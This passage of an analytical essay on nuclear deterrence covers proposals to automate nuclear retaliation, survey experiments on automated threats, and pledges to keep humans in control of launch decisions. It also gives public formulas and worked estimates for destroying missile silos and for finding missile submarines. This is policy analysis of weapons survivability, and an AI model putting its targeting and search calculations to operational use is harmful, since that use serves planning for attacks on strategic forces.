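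Lowther and McGiffin also argue for automation on the grounds that the United States can no longer count on retaliating in time. But theirs is a proposal by two analysts, and American policy has gone in the opposite direction. One system and one proposal cannot establish a general rule about states, so the thesis is best taken as a plausible account of incentives. It gives survivability another advantage, because a government that protects its weapons and command links has less reason to hand decisions to machines.

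That advantage has limits because, as Horowitz and colleagues describe, governments may also have motives for automating that are unrelated to a first strike. A government that fears a coup might automate its forces so that a few trusted people could control them. A government might also automate, or threaten to, for leverage over an adversary.

### Automation as a threat

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether such leverage exists. The idea goes back to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel may win, because the other driver knows that the first can no longer turn. A leader who threatens nuclear war may be bluffing, since carrying out the threat would be suicidal, but a computer programmed to fire regardless would not back down.

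Their scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other a computer will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect NATO missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

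The first experiment, in September 2023, used 800 members of the British public, about half of whom read about an automated threat and the rest about an ordinary one. Those who read about the automated threat rated Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points more likely and an accidental launch 13 points more likely. Among them, 20 percent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read about the ordinary threat. Even so, support for using missiles and aircraft stayed between 42 and 47 percent.

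Everyone in the first experiment began with a vague warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that after this warning, 35 percent thought nuclear use more likely than not if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit nuclear threat of either kind, 56 percent did. Much of the effect of an automated threat therefore comes from making a clear nuclear threat at all.

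The second experiment, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, removed the sentences that said whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more credible, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

For the third, the polling company YouGov surveyed 117 British MPs in October 2024, and each MP read both versions in random order. Support for crossing Putin's line was about nine percentage points lower under the automated threat (p ≈ 0.02). But the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both cases and did not rate an accident as significantly more likely under automation.

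Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, wrote in an August summary of the same three experiments that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. That claim is stronger than the results for the MPs, who were more willing to back down but did not find the threat more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought that automation would make backing down easier to justify to voters. The study does not show which explanation is right. With 117 people and three outcomes, a p-value of 0.02 is only suggestive.

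The scenario also removes the main practical obstacle to making such a threat. Respondents learned that the system was switched on, but a real government would have to convince its adversary of that, and software is easy to lie about. And the imagined system fires before any nuclear explosion, in response to conventional weapons, to protect a conquest. The experiments provide some reason to worry that an aggressor might find automation useful, but little evidence about whether a system like Perimeter deters a first strike.

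### Promises to keep humans in control

Several governments have promised not to automate retaliation. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* lists a 2022 joint statement in which the United States, Britain and France agreed on the need to "maintain human control" of nuclear launches. In November 2023, more than 40 countries joined the United States in endorsing a broader declaration on the responsible military use of artificial intelligence. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not been part of the 2022 statement.

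Russia, which inherited Perimeter, is the most important state without such a pledge. Schwartz and Horowitz wrote in January 2026 that it had made none.

The Lima statement does not define the decision that humans must control. Perimeter, as Podvig describes it, would probably comply, because an officer gives the final order. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode is harder to classify. A president would have chosen the responses and switched the system on, so a government could claim that a human had decided, even though no human had judged whether the attack was real.

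The statement also does not cover the work that leads up to a decision. If software filters the sensor data, estimates the size of an attack and recommends a response, a president with three minutes to decide may have no practical choice but to accept the recommendation. People tend to trust computer output too readily, and time pressure makes it harder to check.

Verification is a further problem. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but they cannot see whether a command system still requires a person to act, so engineers could remove that step undetected. A government that was confident of its ability to retaliate would have little to gain by cheating. If Horowitz and colleagues are right, a government would be most tempted to cheat after losing that confidence, probably during a crisis.

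## How many silo-based missiles survive a first strike

A government that plans to wait before retaliating needs to know what weapons it would have left after a first strike. The question is hardest for missiles in silos, because an attacker knows where every silo is. According to recent studies, the United States has 400 Minuteman missiles in silos, each carrying one warhead. Estimates of how many would survive a Russian attack range from a handful to more than half, and most of the difference comes from assumptions about how accurately Russian warheads would land.

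### Hardness, accuracy and kill probability

A silo is a concrete and steel tube sunk in the ground, with an armoured door at surface level. Analysts rate its hardness by the highest blast pressure, in pounds per square inch (psi), after which the missile inside could still launch. *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos* (Snyder, 2024) gives 2,000 psi for American silos and 900 to 1,500 for Russian ones. The concrete could withstand more, but the missile is the weak point because the blast wave shakes the ground and moves the silo sideways, so the wall hits the missile. Engineers can fit better shock absorbers, but these take up some of the space the missile needs to swing in.

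For a warhead exploding at ground level, the peak pressure P at a distance d is roughly

P = 3,300(Y/d³) + 192(Y/d³)^0.5

where P is in psi, Y is the explosive yield in megatons and d is in thousands of feet. Setting P equal to the silo's hardness and solving for d gives the lethal radius (LR), the greatest distance at which the explosion would destroy the target. For a one-megaton warhead and a 2,000-psi silo, it is 369 metres.

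Accuracy is measured by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the target within which half the warheads land. If the misses follow a normal distribution, the chance that one warhead destroys the silo, called the single-shot kill probability (SSPK), is

SSPK = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

A warhead whose CEP equals its lethal radius has an even chance of destroying a silo. Halving the CEP raises the chance to 94 percent. Arguments about silos are mostly about accuracy because achieving the same gain with a bigger explosion would take eight times the yield. The lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield.

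If an attacker aims n warheads at each of N silos, and a fraction r of the warheads work, the expected number of surviving missiles is

survivors = N(1 − r × SSPK)^n

The formula treats every warhead as an independent attempt, which is only approximately true. Warheads on the same missile are all lost if that missile fails. If r and SSPK are both 0.8, two warheads from different missiles leave 13 percent of the silos intact, while two from the same missile leave 23 percent, so a careful planner would target each silo with warheads from different missiles. The first explosion over a silo may also destroy a warhead arriving just behind it, an effect called fratricide. Nobody has ever fired hundreds of long-range missiles at once. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, thought it very likely that most published studies greatly exaggerated American losses,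 mainly because they disregarded such uncertainties.

### The window of vulnerability

The best-known dispute about these numbers began in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union started putting several separately aimed warheads on each of its large land-based missiles, so that one missile could threaten several silos. By the end of the decade, American analysts often assumed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of the American silo missiles by firing 210 of its own 1,400.

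American submarines and bombers could still have devastated the Soviet Union after such an attack. But critics of the SALT II arms treaty thought only the land-based missiles could attack Soviet silos. They thought a president who had lost those missiles might do nothing, because if he retaliated against cities, the Soviet Union would have enough missiles left to destroy American cities in return. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the first SALT agreement, argued that Moscow could exploit this in a crisis without attacking. His opponents, among them the physicist Richard Garwin and the former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, doubted the attack would work and thought no Soviet leader could count on an American president not to retaliate.

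Nitze's side used the term "window of vulnerability" for the dangerous years from the early 1980s until new American missiles arrived. Whether the window existed depended on how accurate Soviet missiles were. In 1974 American intelligence agencies estimated that the new Soviet missiles had a CEP of about 470 metres, and thought that a later generation might reach 280 metres in the early 1980s. A panel of outside experts known as Team B challenged this in 1976, and later estimates used about 400 metres. In October 1977 the Soviet Union began testing upgraded versions of its missiles. American analysts apparently took these for the later generation, arriving early, and estimated their CEP at 220 to 280 metres.

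Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, checked these figures against Soviet records kept by Vitalii Kataev, an official who advised the Communist Party leadership on the defence industry. The first Soviet multiple-warhead missiles had a CEP of 650 to 700 metres, so even the 1974 estimate overstated their accuracy. After flight tests, Soviet planners estimated the upgraded missiles' CEP at 350 to 400 metres. The Soviet Union decided to develop missiles accurate to 220 metres only in 1983 and deployed them from 1988.

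The United States then had 1,000 Minutemen. By the standard formula, if two half-megaton warheads had reached each 2,000-psi silo, 85 to 220 missiles would have survived at the accuracy the Americans assumed, and 380 to 475 at the accuracy the Soviet planners assumed. An American threat assessment of 1981, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Military Power*, gave each warhead on the ten-warhead SS-18 a better than even chance of destroying a silo. With the Soviet figures, the chance is about 35 percent. Podvig's fuller calculation, which also accounted for how many missiles of each type were in service, showed that in 1991 the Soviet Union barely reached the capability that American intelligence had reported a decade earlier.

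The accuracy figures come from one official's papers, but they are Soviet records of Soviet tests, so they are much better evidence than outside estimates. The records are less conclusive about what Soviet leaders wanted. Podvig concludes that Soviet leaders never sought the ability to disarm the United States, but better accuracy was a main goal of the upgrade, and an accurate missile is useful for a first strike as well as for retaliation.

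American politicians dropped the issue before anyone knew the Soviet figures. In 1983 the Scowcroft commission, which advised President Reagan on land-based missiles, decided that one part of the force could be vulnerable as long as other parts were not. The Pentagon had wanted to shuttle its new ten-warhead MX missile among thousands of shelters, but put 50 in Minuteman silos instead. According to *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers*, by the Princeton physicist von Hippel (2024), the Pentagon also adopted launch under attack for all its silo missiles on an "interim" basis and has never ended the policy. Von Hippel adds that the MX and the Trident II submarine missile were accurate enough to create a real window of vulnerability for Soviet silos.

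### Montoya and Kemp's simulation

In War on the Rocks, Montoya and Kemp based their argument against launch under attack on a simulation of Russian attacks on the 400 Minuteman missiles. In the first three attacks, Russia aims one, two or three warheads at every silo. In the fourth, it fires all its deployed ballistic missiles, including those on submarines and mobile launchers, which allows three warheads for 214 silos and four for the other 186. They ran each attack 10,000 times with random misses. They assumed that every Russian missile and warhead worked and that no warhead's explosion destroyed another warhead, both of which favour the attacker.

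The smallest attack left 205 missiles and the largest left 102, each give or take 9. These margins cover only chance variation in where the warheads fall, not uncertainty about how accurate Russian missiles are or how hard the silos are. *No Winning Moves* (Montoya, 2021), the undergraduate thesis behind the article, estimated that 132 to 225 silos would survive a first strike that also hit refineries, ports and the electricity grid.

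The results of the smallest and largest attacks are hard to reconcile. If 205 of 400 silos survive one warhead each, a warhead's kill probability is about 0.49. If every warhead in the largest attack had that probability, about 42 missiles would survive, not 102. For 102 to survive, each warhead after the first must have a kill probability of about 0.25.

Montoya and Kemp do not explain the difference in the article, but their method suggests two possible reasons. The Russian force mixes different missiles, and they assigned warheads to targets to get the best performance. An attack with 400 warheads can use the best ones, while an attack with nearly 1,400 has to use all of them. The warheads from one missile can also land only so far apart, so some good warheads may be unable to reach the silos where they would do the most damage. Either effect would make the additional warheads less useful.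 This is an inference, though a factor of two in kill probability is plausible for a mixed force.

The figure of 0.49 is more doubtful. It implies that the average warhead's CEP is about equal to its lethal radius. An 800-kiloton Russian SS-18 warhead would then have a CEP of some 340 metres, hardly better than the Soviet missiles of 1979, and a 100-kiloton warhead would have one of about 170 metres. Snyder assumes a CEP of 120 metres for the SS-18 warhead and calculates a kill probability of 0.99 against an American silo. He cautions that nobody has publicly confirmed this accuracy, but expects at least some Russian missiles to have it.

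The table applies the standard formula to 400 silos. The formula gives the middle value, 0.81, for an 800-kiloton warhead with a CEP of 220 metres, the accuracy of the best late-Soviet missiles.

| Kill probability per warhead | Share of warheads that work | Survivors, one warhead per silo | Survivors, two per silo | Survivors, three per silo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 100% | 204 | 104 | 53 |
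| 0.49 | 80% | 243 | 148 | 90 |
| 0.81 | 100% | 76 | 14 | 3 |
| 0.81 | 80% | 141 | 50 | 17 |
| 0.99 | 100% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 80% | 83 | 17 | 4 |

If Russian warheads are very accurate, most of the missiles that survive do so because Russian weapons failed. Montoya and Kemp say that 100 to 200 missiles would survive "even under the most pessimistic assumptions", but those assumptions are pessimistic about reliability and fratricide, and apparently not about accuracy. If Snyder's figure holds for most of the Russian force, two warheads per silo would leave fewer than 20 missiles even if a fifth of the warheads failed. The public evidence does not settle which accuracy is right, and the history of the 1970s is a reason to distrust confident estimates in either direction. The answer can also change quickly as missiles improve. *ICBM vulnerability*, a paper in the American Journal of Physics,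 judged that American silos might still survive when it was published but would "certainly be vulnerable" by the mid-1990s.

### Is the force stronger after the attack?

Montoya and Kemp also claim that the United States might have more weapons per target after riding out an attack than before it. They count 126 Russian missile silos, seven bases for mobile missiles, three bomber bases and two submarine bases. They allow two warheads for each silo and four for each base, because a base is large enough to need two aim points. That takes 300 of the 400 American missiles, leaving 100 for other targets such as political leaders and war industry.

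If Russia has fired everything, the United States has no need to hit the empty silos. It would have 102 missiles left for its other targets, to which it had originally assigned 100. Launching on warning would have gained very little, because 300 of the 400 missiles would have gone to sites the Russian weapons had already left.

This calculation contains a small error. The simulated attack uses only ballistic missiles, so the Russian bombers remain, and their three bases still require 12 warheads. The United States would then have 102 missiles but need 112.

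A larger problem is that Russia might hold weapons back. In Montoya's thesis, Russia has 520 unused warheads after its first strike. If Russia fires one warhead at each American silo, using missiles that carry ten warheads each, it empties 40 silos and keeps 86 loaded, along with its mobile missiles, submarines and bombers. By Montoya and Kemp's rules, the United States would then need 320 missiles and would have 205. Those 205 would be enough only if Russia emptied 98 of its 126 silos.

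In that case, launching on warning would have an advantage only if Russian leaders left their remaining missiles in their silos while the American missiles were in flight. All 400 American missiles would be on their way, 320 of them aimed at targets worth hitting, but Russia would see them coming and have about half an hour to fire the missiles it had kept.

So the claim that the force grows stronger holds, at best, for an all-out attack. Even if that claim is wrong, the United States could still retaliate on a terrible scale. American submarines carry about 1,000 deployed warheads, and those at sea would make up a shortfall of 115 missiles several times over. Waiting could therefore preserve a large share of the retaliatory value even if almost every silo were lost, provided the submarines survived and could receive their orders.

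### Repeated strikes and a larger Russian force

Lowther, who co-wrote the proposal for an American dead hand, and Derek Williams, a B-52 officer, replied to Montoya and Kemp in War on the Rocks. Lowther and Williams agree that silos are hard to destroy, and they want more survivable forces, such as mobile missiles and dispersed bombers. Their main objection is that Russia could attack in stages, which they call "shoot-look-shoot". If the American missiles could not launch quickly, Russia could fire a first salvo, use satellites to find out which silos still worked, and fire again at those.

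Russia would need far fewer warheads if it attacked in rounds, firing one warhead at each silo and then one at each silo that survived the previous round. With a kill probability of 0.49 and perfect information about the damage, three rounds would use about 710 warheads and leave about 54 missiles. Aiming three warheads at every silo from the start would leave the same number but use 1,200. If Russia continued beyond three rounds, it could expect to destroy all 400 missiles with about 820 warheads. Montoya and Kemp's largest attack used 1,386 warheads and left 102 missiles intact.

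The attacker is unlikely to know exactly which missiles it has destroyed. If Snyder is right about how silos fail, a missile can be wrecked inside a silo that still looks intact. A satellite might show how far a crater is from the silo door, and the attacker could guess from that whether the missile survived, but some guesses would be wrong.

The bigger problem with shoot-look-shoot is that a second round takes another half hour to arrive. By then nuclear explosions on American soil have removed any doubt about the attack, and the president can fire whatever is left. Shoot-look-shoot therefore works only against missiles that cannot be fired soon after the first explosions. Lowther and Williams assume the missiles would be this slow because they think the United States could prove it had given up launch under attack only by de-alerting, which means making physical or procedural changes that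 lengthen the time needed to launch. Montoya and Kemp instead propose a change of policy, which a later president could reverse. Under their plan, the missiles can stay ready to fire while the president waits for a confirmed detonation. Lowther and Williams's argument is good against slow missiles but much weaker against waiting. It could still hold against waiting if the first round killed the president or cut the links to the silos, so that nobody could give the order before the second round arrived.

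They also expect Russia to begin with conventional cruise or hypersonic missiles against radars, command posts, bombers on the ground and submarines in port, leaving its ballistic missiles for the silos. This would not reduce the 102 surviving silo-based missiles, because the largest simulated attack already sends every deployed ballistic missile against silos, but it would reduce the rest of the surviving force. American bombers have not been on daily nuclear alert since 1991, and a submarine in port is an easy target, so Montoya and Kemp should not count all bomber and submarine weapons as safe.

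The third objection concerns the number of deployed warheads. Lowther and Williams argued that a Russian first strike was very unlikely until Russia had deployed many more warheads than the United States. When they wrote, Russia had just suspended its participation in New START, the treaty that limited both countries' deployed warheads. The treaty's term ended in 2026, so its limits no longer prevent such a buildup.

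In 2024 von Hippel estimated that the United States and Russia each had about 1,500 deployed warheads on strategic ballistic missiles. If Russia doubled the 1,386 warheads of the largest simulated attack, and the added ones were no more effective than the later ones in the simulation, about 38 American missiles would survive instead of 102. Fratricide would save some more, since about seven warheads would now fall on each silo. Lowther and Williams also note that the 400 missiles are spread over 450 silos, and an attacker who does not know which 50 are empty has to aim at all of them. Greater accuracy would still help Russia more than greater numbers. At a kill probability of 0.81 and perfect reliability, 800 warheads would leave about 14 missiles.

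The United States could respond by putting more warheads on its own missiles, but this would make the silos more attractive targets. After a policy review in 2010, the Obama administration decided to cut each Minuteman from three warheads to one. In Montoya and Kemp's smallest attack, Russia uses 400 warheads to destroy 195 American ones. If each missile carried three, the same attack would destroy 585. More American warheads would also survive, 615 instead of 205, which would help a president who waited. But Russia would destroy more warheads than it used, and a president would have one more reason to launch before the silos were hit. Hobson, comparing ways of basing American and Soviet missiles, had recommended single warheads in existing silos as a quick way to make both forces more stable. In 2024 a Senate committee was pressing the Pentagon for a plan to add warheads to the missiles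 faster.

### Conventional attack and the Sentinel missile

Snyder examines how conventional warheads could destroy silos. A cruise missile could burrow into the ground beside a silo and explode, shaking it hard enough to wreck the missile inside. The lethal radius is only about 7 metres for an American Tomahawk against an American silo, but precision weapons like this have a CEP below 3 metres, and at 3 metres the formula gives a kill probability of 98 percent. Under the assumptions least favourable to the attacker that Snyder considered reasonable, including a CEP of 4 metres, the probability drops to 59 percent. He based these calculations on old nuclear tests and a simple model of a silo's shock absorbers, and he asks for more detailed simulations to check them. He doubts that Russia or China has enough suitable missiles to threaten the whole American force now, but expects that they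 eventually will. Lowther and Williams fault Montoya and Kemp for ignoring conventional attack, but think Russia is unlikely to use conventional weapons against the silos themselves.

A president facing such an attack would have to either lose the Minutemen or launch them before they were hit, which would make the United States the first to use nuclear weapons, in response to an attack on thinly populated land with ordinary explosives. Carnegie Endowment's *Assessing U.S. Options for the Future of the ICBM Force* (2022), a study paid for by the Defense Department, warned that Russia or China could plausibly pose this threat within a couple of decades. It also reported sceptics' answer that Russia has long threatened a nuclear response to a conventional attack on its silos, and that an American threat of the same kind might deter just as well.

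The timing matters because the Air Force plans to replace all 400 Minutemen with a new missile, Sentinel, which is supposed to serve until 2075. Pentagon officials told the Carnegie Endowment in 2022 that it was too late for anything else. After choosing a new missile, the government skipped the work needed to extend the Minuteman's life, and the officials said the Minuteman could not be kept going at a reasonable cost after 2030. The Carnegie study found this plausible but could not verify it, and called for an independent classified review.

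No one in the study's workshops thought it politically or economically feasible to make the new missiles mobile when replacement began. The United States was therefore planning to keep its land-based missiles at known locations for another half century, although the study expected conventional weapons to threaten the silos well before then.

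## Missile submarines and the search for them

Even very accurate warheads cannot destroy a missile submarine at sea if the attacker cannot find it. The submarine's owner can therefore wait hours or days before responding and lose almost none of its ability to retaliate, as long as launch orders can still reach the submarine.

### How a submarine stays hidden

Light and radar waves fade quickly in seawater, but sound can travel a long way, so a submarine hides mainly by being quiet. Its noise comes from the propeller and the machinery that turns the reactor's heat into motion. Builders isolate the machinery so that little vibration reaches the hull, and they coat the hull with a material that absorbs sonar pulses. The crew also stays slow and deep, which is easy on a missile submarine because it doesn't need to reach a particular destination. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*,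 notes that nuclear submarines are so hard for other submarines to detect that they occasionally collide. Two missile submarines, the British *Vanguard* and the French *Triomphant*, collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

Missiles with a range of thousands of miles also let a boat patrol across a huge area of ocean. American boats have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific, where they patrol largely without help from other ships or aircraft.

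No navy can keep its whole fleet on patrol, because boats need repairs and crews need rest. The United States has 14 Ohio-class missile submarines, and public estimates usually put eight to ten at sea at any time. Britain and France each have four and always keep at least one on patrol. Stefanick counts 11 Russian boats in 2023 and expects China to have about eight. India had commissioned two by 2024, too few for continuous patrols.

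### The search calculation

The standard formula for a random search shows how much the size of the ocean helps. If a searcher detects every submarine within a strip of width W and moves at speed v for a time t, it sweeps an area of Wvt. If the submarine is equally likely to be anywhere in an area A and moves unpredictably, the chance of finding it is

P = 1 − exp(−Wvt/A)

The exponential appears because the submarine may move into water that the searcher has already covered. An orderly search is certain to find a stationary target once it has covered the whole area. The same effort has only a 63 percent chance of finding a moving target, and reaching 95 percent takes three times as long.

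A searcher sweeping a strip 10 nautical miles wide at 15 knots (nautical miles per hour) covers 3,600 square nautical miles in 24 hours. In an area of one million square nautical miles, its chance of finding a given submarine that day is about 0.4 percent. A hundred such searchers would have a 30 percent chance. If four submarines are hiding independently of one another, the chance of finding all four that day is 0.30 to the fourth power, or 0.8 percent.

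The table extends the search with a hundred searchers to two weeks and adds a search area ten times as large, which is closer to the area American submarines can use.

| Days of search | One given boat, 1 million square nautical miles | All four boats, same area | One given boat, 10 million square nautical miles | All four boats, same area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.8% | 3.5% | 0.0002% |
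| 3 | 66% | 19% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 7 | 92% | 71% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 14 | 99% | 97% | 40% | 2.5% |

These numbers overstate what a searcher could do. The US Navy had only 50 attack submarines (the type that hunts ships and other submarines) at the end of the 2022 fiscal year, and a submarine moving at 15 knots makes more noise and detects less with its sonar than a slow one. The formula also assumes perfect detection inside the strip and no false alarms.

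Stefanick works through a more realistic campaign, in which ten American attack submarines search three million square kilometres of coastal sea for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines. Each attack submarine moves at 10 kilometres per hour and sweeps a strip 20 kilometres wide, and the crews already know which fifth of the area each missile submarine is in. If the missile submarines stayed still, the search would take 63 days. If they moved, it would take about 180 days to reach a 95 percent chance of finding each one, and the chance of finding all five would then be only 77 percent. After 60 days, the chance of finding all five would be about 10 percent.

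The number of boats at sea matters almost as much as the area. In the one-day search of the smaller area, a country with one boat on patrol would have a 30 percent chance of losing it, while a country with eight would have a 0.007 percent chance of losing them all. Britain and France, which may have only one boat out, therefore depend much more on each boat's ability to hide.

The multiplication is valid only if finding one boat doesn't help to find the others. A new sensor that worked against one Ohio-class boat would probably work against all of them, and so would stolen patrol plans. *The End of Nuclear Warfighting* (Blair, Sleight and Foley, 2018) mentions another shared risk, a reactor defect that could take a whole class out of service. A single fault that affects every layer of a warning system creates the same difficulty. The formula covers the chance of losing boats independently,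 but not a discovery that makes every boat easier to find.

### Why finding a submarine is not enough

A boat counts as found in the table if a searcher detects it at any time during the search, but a disarming strike requires the attacker to know where every boat is at the same moment. Blair and colleagues propose loading each future American boat with 128 warheads, so an attacker that missed even one boat could face retaliation with that many warheads. Sinking the boats one at a time, as they are found, would warn the owner that its deterrent was under attack.

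A submarine also keeps moving after it is detected. At five knots, a boat last heard 12 hours ago could be anywhere within 60 nautical miles of where it was heard, an area of about 11,000 square nautical miles. Some sensors give only a rough starting point. Finabel (2026) reports that SOSUS, the American network of seabed microphones built in the Cold War, could place a submarine only within a radius of about 97 kilometres. Patrol aircraft then had to drop floating sonar sensors to find it.

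Following a submarine closely avoids this problem, but it is hard to do in secret. A pursuer that only listens can tell the direction of the sound but has to manoeuvre to work out the distance. It must therefore be quieter than its target and able to move at least as fast without being detected.

American attack submarines had those advantages for much of the Cold War. Admiral David Jeremiah, who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled of Soviet missile submarines that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". He may have exaggerated, but his account is strong evidence that putting missiles on submarines does not by itself make them survivable. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such a lead over Russia or China.

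Remote sensors produce false alarms. Suppose satellites checked 30 million square kilometres of ocean every day, one square kilometre at a time, and wrongly reported a submarine in one square out of 10,000. They would produce 3,000 false contacts a day. With ten submarines at sea, there would be 300 false contacts for each real one, even if the satellites detected every submarine. Operators could reduce false alarms by making the system less sensitive, but it would then miss the faint traces of a slow, deep submarine.

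Tracking software can discard contacts that do not line up into a plausible course. But false contacts sometimes line up by chance, and once their density passes a certain threshold, the software loses its real targets, even with unlimited computing power.

### New ways to search

Passive sonar, which only listens, remains the main threat to submarines. Stefanick cites a Chinese study of American sensors in the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre passage between Japanese islands. The study estimated that a seabed array would detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 kilometres, depending on conditions and how the sound was processed, and that an array towed behind a ship would detect one at only 1 to 6 kilometres. The search calculation assumes a strip extending about 9 kilometres on either side, which is beyond the estimated range of a towed array.

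Detection ranges vary so much partly because ocean conditions vary. Background noise in the deep South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Near Hainan, where China bases missile submarines, a small change of direction can weaken the arriving sound by another factor of 100 to 1,000. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) adds that warming changes how sound travels underwater, so current detection ranges may not hold in later decades.

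Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes no noise. Low frequencies travel furthest and are harder for hull coatings to absorb. A missile submarine can detect the pulse from much farther away than the sonar can detect the submarine, which gives it time to turn away. Placing the receivers away from the transmitter makes evasion harder, because they are silent and the submarine cannot tell where they are. Such networks work best near a friendly coast, where ships and cables can support them, so at present they are more useful for protecting missile submarines than for hunting them across an ocean.

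Baker (2024), in *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*, expects drones to make submarines easier to detect and shadow. Drones cost less than crewed submarines, and a state could afford to lose some. Their main weakness is energy. A Chinese study of a large American underwater drone estimated that, even with an improved power source, it could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres per hour, or 560 kilometres at twice that speed. The slower trip would last about twelve days, much less time than a missile submarine spends at sea.

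Several drones could take turns following the same boat, but each would need a replacement nearby when its power ran low. Stefanick assumes that one drone can signal another underwater up to 10 kilometres away, and calculates that covering ten million square kilometres would take about 100,000 drones. Far fewer would be needed if a drone could send up a buoy and call for a replacement by satellite, but it would risk revealing itself, and the replacement might arrive too late. Drones waiting outside a port are a more realistic threat than drones spread across an ocean.

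Satellites can detect submarines on the surface and sometimes just below it. One proposed method is to shine a laser into the water and look for the reflection. Chinese scientists working on such an instrument for ocean research wrote of a "transparent ocean" in the upper layers, which alarmed some Western analysts. The laser is blocked by clouds, which cover 50 to 80 percent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. A satellite passing overhead would also have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine with three of them. Any object of similar size would look the same as a submarine.

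Radar penetrates cloud and can detect the disturbance a submarine's wake makes on the surface. In both Chinese simulations and published American work, the chance of detecting this disturbance falls sharply if the submarine is slow or deep, or the wind is strong. Missile submarines on patrol usually move slowly at depth.

A submarine's steel hull also distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and aircraft can detect the distortion from about a kilometre away. Some researchers claim that quantum sensors could detect it from six kilometres. Because the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, this would take an instrument roughly 200 times as sensitive, which would also pick up many more natural disturbances and decoys.

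If the claim were true and false alarms were not a problem, the chance of finding a submarine would depend on the size of its patrol area. A hundred aircraft, each searching for ten hours at 200 knots, would have a 73 percent chance of finding a given submarine in one million square nautical miles, but only 12 percent in ten million. Russia and China each use roughly the smaller area, where patrol aircraft would have to survive fighters and air-defence missiles.

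Machine learning might improve all these methods. Sandboxx's *New advances in submarine detection could upend nuclear deterrence* argues that artificial intelligence can combine large and varied streams of data faster than people can, and so pick out a submarine's signal. Speed helps only if the sensors have recorded that signal and the difficulty is noticing it. Stefanick found that published systems still perform worse when the signal is faint compared with the background noise, and that nobody has thoroughly tested how well they cope with changing ocean conditions. Horowitz and colleagues add that a disarming strike needs the submarines' locations in real time, which is much harder than finding submarines in old data.

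### The dispute over the transparent ocean

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, finds that only one of the proposed technologies, artificial intelligence applied to passive sonar, would improve detection, and he calls the gains evolutionary rather than revolutionary. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. The search formula shows why an evolutionary gain may not matter much. If better software doubled the sweep width, the chance that a hundred searchers would find one boat in ten million square nautical miles in a day would rise from 3.5 percent to 7 percent. The same improvement would matter much more in a small sea.

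In *Transparent Oceans?*, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) warned that by the 2050s it may become impossible to keep submarines hidden. They worry that many kinds of sensors will improve together, and that a combination might find submarines even if no single technology could. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a five-layer Chinese network, from the seabed to space, that is meant to cover the western Pacific. They cite a joint exercise with Russia in August 2025 as an early demonstration of such a network.

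A Chinese network in the western Pacific could seriously endanger American attack submarines, which have to go there to fight, but it threatens American missile submarines much less because they can stay away. Evidence that submarines are becoming easier to find near China is therefore only weak evidence that the American second-strike force is becoming vulnerable.

*Anti-submarine warfare technologies and Transparent Oceans*, an article in the Indian defence magazine FORCE, says the oceans are unlikely to become transparent soon, but quotes a warning from the scholar Daniel Moran that radio telescopes have become 10,000 times more sensitive in fifty years. The comparison is a useful caution against assuming that submarines will always be hard to find, though submarines, unlike stars, can change course and release decoys to avoid detection.

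Stefanick is confident mainly because of countermeasures. An underwater loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine can send a hunter after the wrong target. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises Surrogat, an underwater drone that can imitate a submarine and has a range of 1,400 kilometres. Noise can mask a submarine from listening arrays, and false radar echoes can mislead satellites, although making the echoes convincing requires knowing the satellite's position precisely.

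The defender can also use seabed sensors in protected waters to detect a hostile submarine before it finds a missile submarine. If the hostile submarine would, on average, meet sensors three times as often as the missile submarine, the defender has a three-in-four chance of detecting it first. A missile submarine that suspects it is being followed can lead the follower past those sensors, a practice that Cold War analysts called "delousing".

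A secret breakthrough is harder to rule out. Stefanick argues that a surveillance system covering whole oceans would need so many satellites, sensors and communication links that the targeted country would notice it and prepare. This argument is persuasive for large sensor networks, but less so for new software that extracts more information from existing sensors. Blair and colleagues accept that a breakthrough might go undetected until it was too late to respond. For that reason, they would keep 40 bombers in reserve and put some on alert if the submarines seemed to be at risk.

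### Whose submarines can hide

Cote (2019) wrote that whether submarines are getting harder to hide depends on whose submarines they are, who is hunting them, and where. American boats leave port for two large oceans, and the Ohio class was the quietest in the world when it entered service. The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear review called American missile submarines on patrol "virtually undetectable", according to Defense One (2020). British and French boats are also quiet and can hide in the Atlantic, but there are far fewer of them.

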